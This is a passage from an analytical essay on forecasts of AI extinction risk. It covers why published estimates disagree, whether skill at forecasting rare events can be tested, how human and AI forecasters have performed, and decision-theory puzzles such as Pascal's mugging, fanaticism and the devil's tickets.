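| Global catastrophe instead of extinction | AI experts, 2022 | 3% | 12% | 4 |
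| Rapid instead of slow AI progress | Expert panel, 2026 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| AI experts instead of superforecasters | 2022 tournament, extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Concerned group instead of sceptics | 2023 collaboration, final | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |

Much of the difference between studies' headline results comes from their definitions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts judged that, if companies and governments carried on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. The 2026 panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at only 0.3%. But the 2025 survey counted a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic, and $100 billion is less than Hurricane Katrina cost, according to Carlsmith.

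People disagree widely even within a single exercise, where everyone answers the same question, so differing definitions can't be the reason. Different expectations about AI progress explain some of the disagreement. The 2026 experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 would be five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, so two people who agree about everything else could differ by that much. But the sceptics and the concerned group in 2023 both expected powerful AI this century, and their estimates still differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

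Most of the remaining disagreement seems to come from broader views about how the world changes and which arguments to trust. As Lohn noted, the sceptics reasoned from slow change, while the concerned group reasoned from past extinctions. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted as a guide to the future.

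In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks. This suggests a general difference in how people judge unlikely disasters, or in how freely they use small percentages. The pattern would be hard to explain if people disagreed only because they knew different things about AI.

Each side also tends to think the other is predicting the less natural outcome. Sceptics think extinction requires a long series of things to go wrong, while the concerned group summarised its case by saying that survival requires many things to go right. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left this out when they described the concerned view. Breaking the problem into steps, as Carlsmith did, won't settle which outcome is more natural, since people can list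 steps for either one.

Another commenter thought the sceptics had the better of the exchange. If a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their forecasting record, he wrote, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the usual presumption against long arguments about the future. He added that people who work on AI safety have more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. This is a fair reason to lower very high estimates, but it depends on how far a record of predicting elections and wars carries over to superintelligence. (Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's progress over the next three years, the superforecasters by more, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports.)

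Concerned and sceptical forecasters disagree about whose opinion should count as evidence. Participants in 2023 considered how their forecasts would change if, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their own estimates of the risk. The median concerned participant's forecast would drop from 25% to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs. A convincing theoretical solution to alignment would lower the concerned group's forecast to 2% and leave the median sceptic's unchanged.

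## Whether skill at estimating such risks can be tested

When two forecasters disagree, people usually check how their earlier forecasts turned out. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this doesn't work for very unlikely events. A forecaster could have an excellent record on elections and interest rates while giving a 1% chance to dangers whose real chance is one in a million. They think no scoring rule would penalize her enough for anyone to notice the error.

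### A hundred million questions

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. Each gets a different set of questions, and the true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both forecasters know the true probability for each question. F always states it, and G does too unless it is below 1%, in which case she says 1%. F is therefore the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many questions each must answer before F has a 95% chance of getting the better score.

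Let ε be G's lowest possible answer, here 0.01. Rounding up affects only a fraction ε of the questions, and on those F's expected advantage is small: roughly ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all the questions, it is roughly ε² or ε³, which is 0.0001 or 0.000001 per question. Luck has a much bigger effect. The scores have a variance of about 0.1, so chance typically moves an average over N questions by √(0.1/N). That has to be well below F's advantage before anyone can see the advantage, which requires approximately:

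- Logarithmic score: N = 1/ε⁴ = 100 million questions
- Brier score: N = 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion questions

No forecaster will ever answer that many questions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates tail risks (the risks of rare and very harmful events), the error is "simply empirically undetectable".

### Giving both forecasters the same questions

The numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so F can lose just because her set contained more upsets. A sensible organiser would give them the same set. Their scores would then be identical on 99% of the questions, and the luck on those would cancel out. Only the variance of the difference between their scores would matter, and it is far smaller. (The recalculation that follows is original and doesn't come from Narayanan and Kapoor.)

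Take a question whose true probability, p, is below ε. Under the logarithmic score, G's penalty is larger than F's by about ε − p if the event doesn't happen. If it does happen, G's penalty is smaller by ln(ε/p). Averaging over all values of p from 0 to 1, F's lead per question has a mean of about ε²/4 and a variance of about ε²/4. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when:

N = 1.645² × variance ÷ mean² ≈ 2.7 × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

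If the organiser asks only about events with true probabilities below 1%, the mean and variance both rise to about ε/4, and N falls to 2.7 × 4/ε, or about 1,100. For the Brier score, the mean is ε³/3 and the variance is ε⁴/3 over the whole range of probabilities. For the rare events alone, they are ε²/3 and ε³/3.

| How the organiser runs the test | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
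| Different questions, whole range of probabilities (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Same questions, whole range | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

The bottom row is approximate because only about five of the 1,100 events would happen. Nobody can look up true probabilities outside a thought experiment, but an organiser can pick the questions where G's answer is 1%.

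The exaggeration that worries Narayanan and Kapoor most is even easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster says 1% for each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so people would have good reason to doubt her. Checking very low estimates takes far more events, about 30,000 to tell one in ten thousand from one in a million in the same way. A test of a practical size can therefore detect a forecaster who says 1% too often, but it can't confirm an estimate of one in a million.

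The events also have to be unrelated. A financial crisis can make many banks fail together, so in a crisis year, three hundred questions about whether particular banks will fail are closer to one test of skill than to three hundred.

A larger problem is that none of these questions would be about extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with a superb record of forecasting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record shouldn't make anyone expect aliens, because forecasting elections is too different from forecasting an alien landing. This applies their reference-class objection to the forecaster's record instead of the event, and adding more questions about coups or dam failures wouldn't answer it. Someone would need to show that people who are good at forecasting such events are also good at estimating the risk of extinction from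 AI.

### What the 2022 forecasters got right

The 2022 tournament offers some evidence, because its participants made short-term forecasts as well as estimates of extinction risk. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Those questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament.

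They did less well on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
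| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters' if they were independent. But the same advances in AI produced all four, so the evidence in the experts' favour is weaker than that. The Olympiad result alone is less than four times as likely on the experts' figures.

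Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year; superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. They may have been closer on AI partly because people tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on, and AI happened to advance quickly.

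Individually, the members of neither group could beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Both rules do well on such questions, but a rule that always predicts no change will never predict a catastrophe, so it can score very well on 38 questions and still be useless for judging the risk of a catastrophe.

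The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their views about risks up to 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If skill at short-range forecasting helped people judge the risk of extinction, the best forecasters should have leaned towards whichever answer was closer to the truth.

This doesn't prove that the skill fails to carry over. Luck has a large effect on scores over 38 questions, which could hide a modest connection. Participants were also a selected group with similar levels of skill, which makes any connection harder to see. But these results don't support the claim that the better forecasters gave the low estimates of extinction risk, or the high ones.

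Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that people who gave any weight to such estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that trained generalists predict better than specialists. The 2025 results give little support to that preference, since the generalists were no better overall and were worse on AI.

### Too slow about AI

The same weakness appeared in forecasting contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests by the widest margin, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters were still too cautious.

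In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd found that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

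He included his own mistakes. His formal forecasts as a member of the institute's expert panel were higher than most other people's, and AI still exceeded several of them.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
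| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

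Todd chose which forecasts to include, and he graded some informal statements by eye, so his essay is less rigorous than the 2025 study. He also reports that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

### Faster progress and greater danger

An estimate of extinction risk depends on how soon powerful AI arrives and on how likely it is to kill everyone once it does. The superforecasters' errors about test scores and revenue are evidence only about the timing, so they don't show that superforecasters underestimated the danger too, although people worried about extinction sometimes cite them that way.

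In the 2022 tournament's follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed that general AI would arrive by 2070, but it was still only a sixth of the experts'. So a typical superforecaster who admitted being completely wrong about the speed of progress would still be far less worried than the experts.

Rapid progress can also be evidence against a particular fear. Suppose someone believed in 2022 that any AI able to win a mathematics gold medal would soon cause a catastrophe. Such systems arrived earlier than she expected and no catastrophe followed, so she should become less confident in her theory. This has little effect on people who expect the danger to begin only when AI can outplan everyone trying to stop it. They can reply that fast progress means that point will probably come sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and that this should raise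 estimates of the risk by 2040 more than estimates of the risk by 2100.

The superforecasters' errors do weaken one argument for their low estimates, which is that their track record makes those estimates trustworthy. Their forecasts about AI are the worst part of that record.

People with good records of predicting AI have a similar problem. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*. The technical predictions mostly held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves before answering and then become agents, but the predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't. Nardo thinks politics and the economy will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and extrapolating trends doesn't help much in predicting those.

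### AI models as forecasters

AI models might be able to settle the question if they forecast better than people, and they have improved quickly. ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes questions about statistics such as share prices, and others from sites where people bet on or forecast events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the questions from those sites, which often require judgment about one-off events.

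"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data can't rule out equal skill, but they can't rule out a modest difference either. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41. The Forecasting Research Institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. According to its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters and the newest models hadn't answered any of the same questions, so the institute adjusted the scores for difficulty. As with F and G, the use of different questions makes a small difference in skill hard to detect.

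Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and with little updating, although discussion and updating are essential to their normal method. It also pointed out that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the betting-site prices it had been shown, which a model could achieve by copying the price and adjusting it slightly. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

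*The Copier Line* (2026), written under the name Dominus, tested whether any forecaster had improved on those prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by repeating the price they were given. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored about 71.

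This matters for extinction because a model has no good market price to start from, since nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die. The published estimates it finds instead are themselves in dispute.

Metaculus compares people and AI at forecasting. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the four highest individual places. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he changed his mind during the year and now thinks AI is close to the best people, though he still compares its recent tournament results to exhibition matches.

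In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and asks how much of that skill carries over to harder ones. Some of these are conditional, such as how a Democratic election win would change the likelihood of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the models have probably improved but are still behind top superforecasters.

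Questions about cause and effect are even harder. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue afterwards, so correctly forecasting both doesn't show that the win would cause the bad economy. The institute is testing models on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. A minister deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know how much the slowdown would change the risk, but she can't observe what happens both with and without it.

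Alexander's other doubt is about AI progress itself, which both human and AI forecasters have underestimated. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Some experts told him they don't see a special problem with forecasting AI. A 5% event happens one time in 20, but repeated misses in the same direction are harder to explain as bad luck.

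AI models could make the test with a thousand rare events practical, because fatigue doesn't limit how many questions they can answer. About half of ForecastBench's betting-site questions already have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks its four leading models about smaller disasters caused by AI, cyberattacks or engineered epidemics, at several levels of harm and over periods as short as six months. Researchers can score those answers long before 2100. If a model repeatedly overestimated the chance of 100,000 deaths, its estimates for billions of deaths would deserve less trust, though a good record on the smaller disasters wouldn't prove that its extinction estimates were reliable.

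### Paying forecasters to predict one another

The 2022 tournament paid people to predict one another's forecasts. This method, called reciprocal scoring, can encourage honest work even though nobody knows the answer. Suppose two teams separately estimate how many lives a lockdown would save, and each earns money for matching the other. A team that expects the other to study the evidence carefully has the best chance of matching its estimate by doing the same. When researchers tried this method on the effects of Covid policies, the forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring.

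Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the method relies on two assumptions: that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess what the others will say. They doubt that either assumption holds for AI. If there is little evidence to find, extra effort won't help much. And since the 2022 results are public, forecasters could easily copy the old medians.

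A superforecaster in a new tournament might come to believe that the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 5%, while knowing, as everyone else does, that the superforecasters' median last time was 0.38%. She will probably earn more by answering 0.5% than 5%. If the others reason the same way, the new median will be close to the old one even if most of them have privately changed their minds, and the organisers may mistake this for stable expert opinion.

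The 2022 participants had no earlier tournament to copy, so this objection applies mainly to repeat tournaments. But they could still do well by judging accurately what other forecasters thought. Those who predicted the others best also tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, but this is a reason to trust their estimates only if the group was right.

### What the 2030 questions can settle

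The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others are about the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, spending on computer research in the United States, the share of the American economy from software and information services, and how many people in rich countries are in the labour force. The set also covers global temperature, clean energy, health emergencies and deaths from nuclear weapons.

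The tournament's forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 will also resolve, but the outcome is unlikely to give much evidence about which group's probability was better. The next table shows how strongly each possible outcome would favour one group's probability over the other's.

| By 2030 | Superforecasters | Experts | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom says general AI exists | 1% | 9% | Favours experts by a factor of 9 | Favours superforecasters by a factor of 1.09 |
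| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 0.01% | 0.35% | Favours experts by a factor of 35 | Favours superforecasters by a factor of 1.003 |

Both groups expect 2030 to pass without a catastrophe, so if it does, that will be almost no evidence for favoring the superforecasters over the experts. A statement from Bostrom would be much stronger evidence, but it would bear on when general AI arrives, not on whether people survive it. It would also depend on his judgment alone, and people who disagree with his definition may reject it.

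The institute plans to use the 2030 results to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about extinction from those who don't. That would be a better test than the 2025 study because it would have more questions and a longer wait between forecast and answer. It would still cover only a small part of the time until 2100. Open Philanthropy has noted that a proper experiment on long-range forecasting takes at least ten years to produce results. Tetlock and colleagues collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 for *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, and they were still analysing them in 2023.

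## Whether a small probability of extinction should guide decisions

Governments will have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can test forecasts of extinction. Some people think the exact probability hardly matters, because even a small chance of losing so many lives justifies a large effort.

The simplest version of this argument is Gowers's estimate of how many lives mathematicians could save by cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points:

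0.001 × 8.2 billion people = 8.2 million lives

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Here there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the mathematicians' work makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it saves everyone. (Gowers writes "0.1%", but he must mean percentage points. Lowering a 10% risk by a thousandth of itself would save an expected 820,000 lives.)

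Gowers counts only people alive now, so a reader can accept his calculation without holding unusual ethical views. But the reader has to believe that mathematicians can lower the risk by as much as Gowers assumes, which nobody has shown.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

The numbers become far larger if future generations count too. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, 10¹⁶ more people could live. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

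Bostrom also considers a future in which people settle space and run minds on computers, which he thinks could contain at least 10⁵² lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, he writes, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives. (Multiplying his inputs actually gives 10³⁰. He could be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing his conclusion, so the probability hardly matters once the stakes are this large.)

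He assumes that a life has the same value whenever it takes place and whether or not the person exists yet. Someone who thinks people lose nothing by never being born will reject this assumption and go back to Gowers's figure of eight million.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say that letting a small probability of extinction guide decisions resembles Pascal's wager. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the reward, eternal happiness, is infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinity, so even a minute chance that God exists outweighs everything a person gives up in this life by believing. By the same reasoning, if extinction is unfathomably bad, preventing it should always be everybody's top priority, however unlikely it is.

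### A mugger without a gun

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) had already shown that finite numbers cause the same trouble as infinity does in the wager, so his defenders can't dismiss the problem just because his numbers are finite. In his dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet in return for ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses because he thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man will keep his promise. When the mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal trusts him even less, because he doubts that the man has that much money.

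So far Pascal is reasoning well. As long as his trust falls faster than the promises grow, no offer can tempt him. The mugger then says he has magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Now that he has committed himself to a fixed probability, the mugger only has to name a large enough prize. Pascal values his wallet as much as one happy day, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days:

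(1 ÷ 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion = 100 happy days

That is 99 more than the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over.

Yudkowsky had named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. In a later paper, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger is in a pub and wants a pint of beer. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than on magic, so the story is much closer to the argument about AI.

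Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, uses "fanaticism" for the general view behind the mugging. Take any probability ε above zero, however small, and any guaranteed good of value v. A fanatic thinks there is always some finite prize V large enough to make the gamble better than the guaranteed good. Anyone who ranks choices by expected value and puts no upper limit on value has to agree, because the gamble has the higher expected value whenever:

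V > v/ε

Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000. She could prevent one death from malaria with certainty, or pay for research that has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of letting blissful minds exist forever on an exotic form of matter. A fanatic would fund the research because its possible benefit is so large.

### The devil's tickets

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences, though most people's first reaction is that it is absurd and they can simply reject it. In the paper's example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. The trade seems good, so she accepts. He then repeatedly offers ten times as many years for another 0.1% cut in the chance, and she accepts each time.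 After 50,000 trades, her ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features:

- Recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism: she should make all the trades.
- Timidity: at some point she may refuse a slightly lower chance of a prize, however much bigger the prize becomes.
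- Non-transitivity: each ticket is better than the one before, but the last isn't better than the first.

People who want to avoid paying the mugger mostly choose some form of timidity, and the most obvious form is to ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714. Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people should treat such probabilities as zero whatever is at stake. Nicholas Smith proposed a similar rule in 2014. But Wilkinson points out that in Smith's preferred version, the threshold for a gamble with finitely many outcomes is always below the probability of the least likely outcome, so the rule wouldn't stop Pascal from handing over his wallet.

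A fixed threshold also leads to different decisions depending on how people describe a risk. Suppose officials ignore every danger with a probability below one in a million, and each of 2,000 pathogens has a one in two million chance of being the one that a rogue AI uses to kill everybody. An official who assesses the pathogens separately can dismiss them all and report that there is no risk. Her colleague, who agrees with her about every pathogen, assesses them together and gets 2,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 1 in 1,000, which is an expected 8.2 million deaths. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that rules of this kind can't avoid depending on how people divide up the possibilities.

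The officials could add up every route to the same outcome before applying the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful rule of this kind, which ignores only the best and worst extremes of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. It handles the pathogens correctly but fails near the threshold, where creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below it would be no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it. A gamble just above the threshold can also still be better than any guaranteed good if its prize is large enough, so the mugger only needs to be slightly more believable. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either to fanatical choices like these or to circular preferences.

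Another way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value. If nothing could be worth more than a trillion lives, a one in 10 quadrillion chance of anything would be worth at most a ten-thousandth of a life, too little to justify accepting the mugger's offer. But once the world is close to the limit, further improvements add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas object that the importance of helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then depend on whether life had gone well in remote galaxies long ago. A limit on how bad things can get seems even worse, because once things were bad enough, another year of suffering would hardly matter.

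Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he finds these consequences harder to believe. His own intuition is against funding the research, but he doubts that intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

Accepting fanaticism has odd results of its own. In the St Petersburg game, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A player who maximizes expected value would therefore give up whatever she won for another turn at the same game. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless people face versions of this problem even if they don't use expected value, unless they give up an even more obvious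 principle. A reckless person will also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good, as in Pascal's original wager.

### Where the risk from AI falls

Someone can have a reasonable view about AI without solving these puzzles, which involve probabilities far smaller than most published estimates of extinction. Ordinary caution is enough to justify acting on a 1% risk. Homeowners insure against fires that strike far fewer than one house in a hundred each year. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP during Covid to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At the official US value of around $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones counts only existing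 lives in this calculation.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk to billions of people would have drastic implications, including much higher spending and perhaps a halt to AI development. They object that nobody has a sound basis for the 1%. (Not everyone acts cautiously at such odds. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, but he treats this as a mistake.)

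If the probability of extinction were one in a billion, removing the whole risk would save an expected 8.2 of the people now alive. Valuing each life at $10 million, that would justify spending about $82 million. Justifying much more would require counting future generations, so that their enormous number offsets the tiny probability, just as the mugger in Pascal's mugging offsets a tiny probability by promising an enormous number of happy days.

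Critics who call worry about AI a Pascal's mugging are claiming that the risk is minute, even though they often say nobody can know the probability. They have to defend that low estimate and allow for the chance that their argument for it is flawed. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared AI with several sets of past cases and got probabilities of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He concluded that the risk "is not a case of Pascal’s mugging". Rejecting all of those comparisons would not show that the risk is as low as one in a billion.

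The charge of reasoning like Pascal does fit people who say the probability makes no difference because the stakes are so high. It fits them even if the true risk turns out to be 20%.

A person may also think extinction is fairly likely but that she can do almost nothing about it. Suppose 1,000 mathematicians contribute equally to Gowers's reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Each lowers the risk by one in a million and saves an expected 8,200 lives. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* compares this sort of work to voting, which few people consider fanatical although one vote hardly ever decides an election. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum essay, agrees that wearing seat belts and helmets isn't fanatical either, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a very large payoff.

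That limit is fair, because wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort and changing careers takes a great deal. Still, if all 1,000 mathematicians ignored their contributions because each was so small, they would lose all 8.2 million, just as the official overlooked the pathogens.

### The humble cosmologist

Critics have another reason to distrust figures like 1%. If a person is so unsure that her guesses cover many orders of magnitude, the highest guesses dominate the average, so admitting ignorance may seem to guarantee a sizeable estimate of the risk.

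titotal (2024) turns this worry into a story in a draft post, *The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox*. A journalist asks a cosmologist for the probability that our universe is a simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. He has no idea. When she presses him, he says the chance is above 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and spreads his belief evenly over the hundred orders of magnitude from there to 1. That means a 1% chance that the risk is between 10% and 100%, a 1% chance that it is between 1% and 10%, and so on. His median is 10⁻⁵⁰. The journalist correctly calculates the average and reports that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown.

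About nine-tenths of that average comes from the highest of his hundred ranges. The average also depends on the lowest probability he chose to consider. If that probability is a, the average is close to −1/ln(a), as a reader pointed out in the comments.

| Lowest probability considered | Average |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 23 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 in 230 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 2,300 |

The more orders of magnitude the cosmologist includes, the lower his average gets, and it can get arbitrarily close to zero. So wide uncertainty doesn't always leave a sizeable risk. He got a sizeable risk because he assigned a 1% probability to shutdown being a serious danger, without any evidence for it.

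titotal thinks the average itself is a bad guide to action. Suppose a machine would certainly protect humanity from a shutdown but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. Going by the averages, the cosmologist should switch it on, because 1 in 1,000 is less than 1 in 230. titotal never would. But if the cosmologist wouldn't either, he probably doesn't believe the 1% he gave to the top range, and should lower it. The median would be a worse guide, because his actual probability of disaster is the average.

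For AI, titotal imagines Harriet, who can't choose between three views. She gives 5% to a view on which doom is almost certain, 70% to one that puts the risk at 1%, and 25% to one that puts it at one in a trillion. Her average is 5.7%, and five of those points come from the most pessimistic view. A critic who thinks her total is too high should argue about whether the pessimistic view deserves 5%. Unlike the cosmologist, Harriet can examine questions such as whether AI could improve itself quickly and whether people would get a warning. Another reader suggested that the journalist should have reported a 1% chance of living in a high-risk world. People would then see a reason to research whether they live in one before taking drastic action.

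titotal's worry about drastic action is serious. In another of his examples, Charlie gives a 1% chance to the theory that a huge data centre in Silicon Valley will kill everyone, and must decide whether to bomb it and risk a nuclear war. titotal says that expected value favours the attack if the war is unlikely to cause extinction. That follows only if Charlie cares about nothing except extinction. If he counts people now alive, preventing a 1% risk saves an expected 82 million. An attack with a one in five chance of starting a war that kills a billion people costs an expected 200 million.

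### When a higher risk makes prevention worth less

People who count future generations usually assume that a higher risk of extinction makes preventing it more important. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that it can make prevention less valuable. His simplest model assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. It also assumes that an action taken now affects only this century's risk. The expected value of the future is then:

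V = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with almost a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, which raises their chance of surviving the century by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which includes this century and the expected value of all the later ones. The benefit is therefore:

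(f × r) × (v/r) = fv

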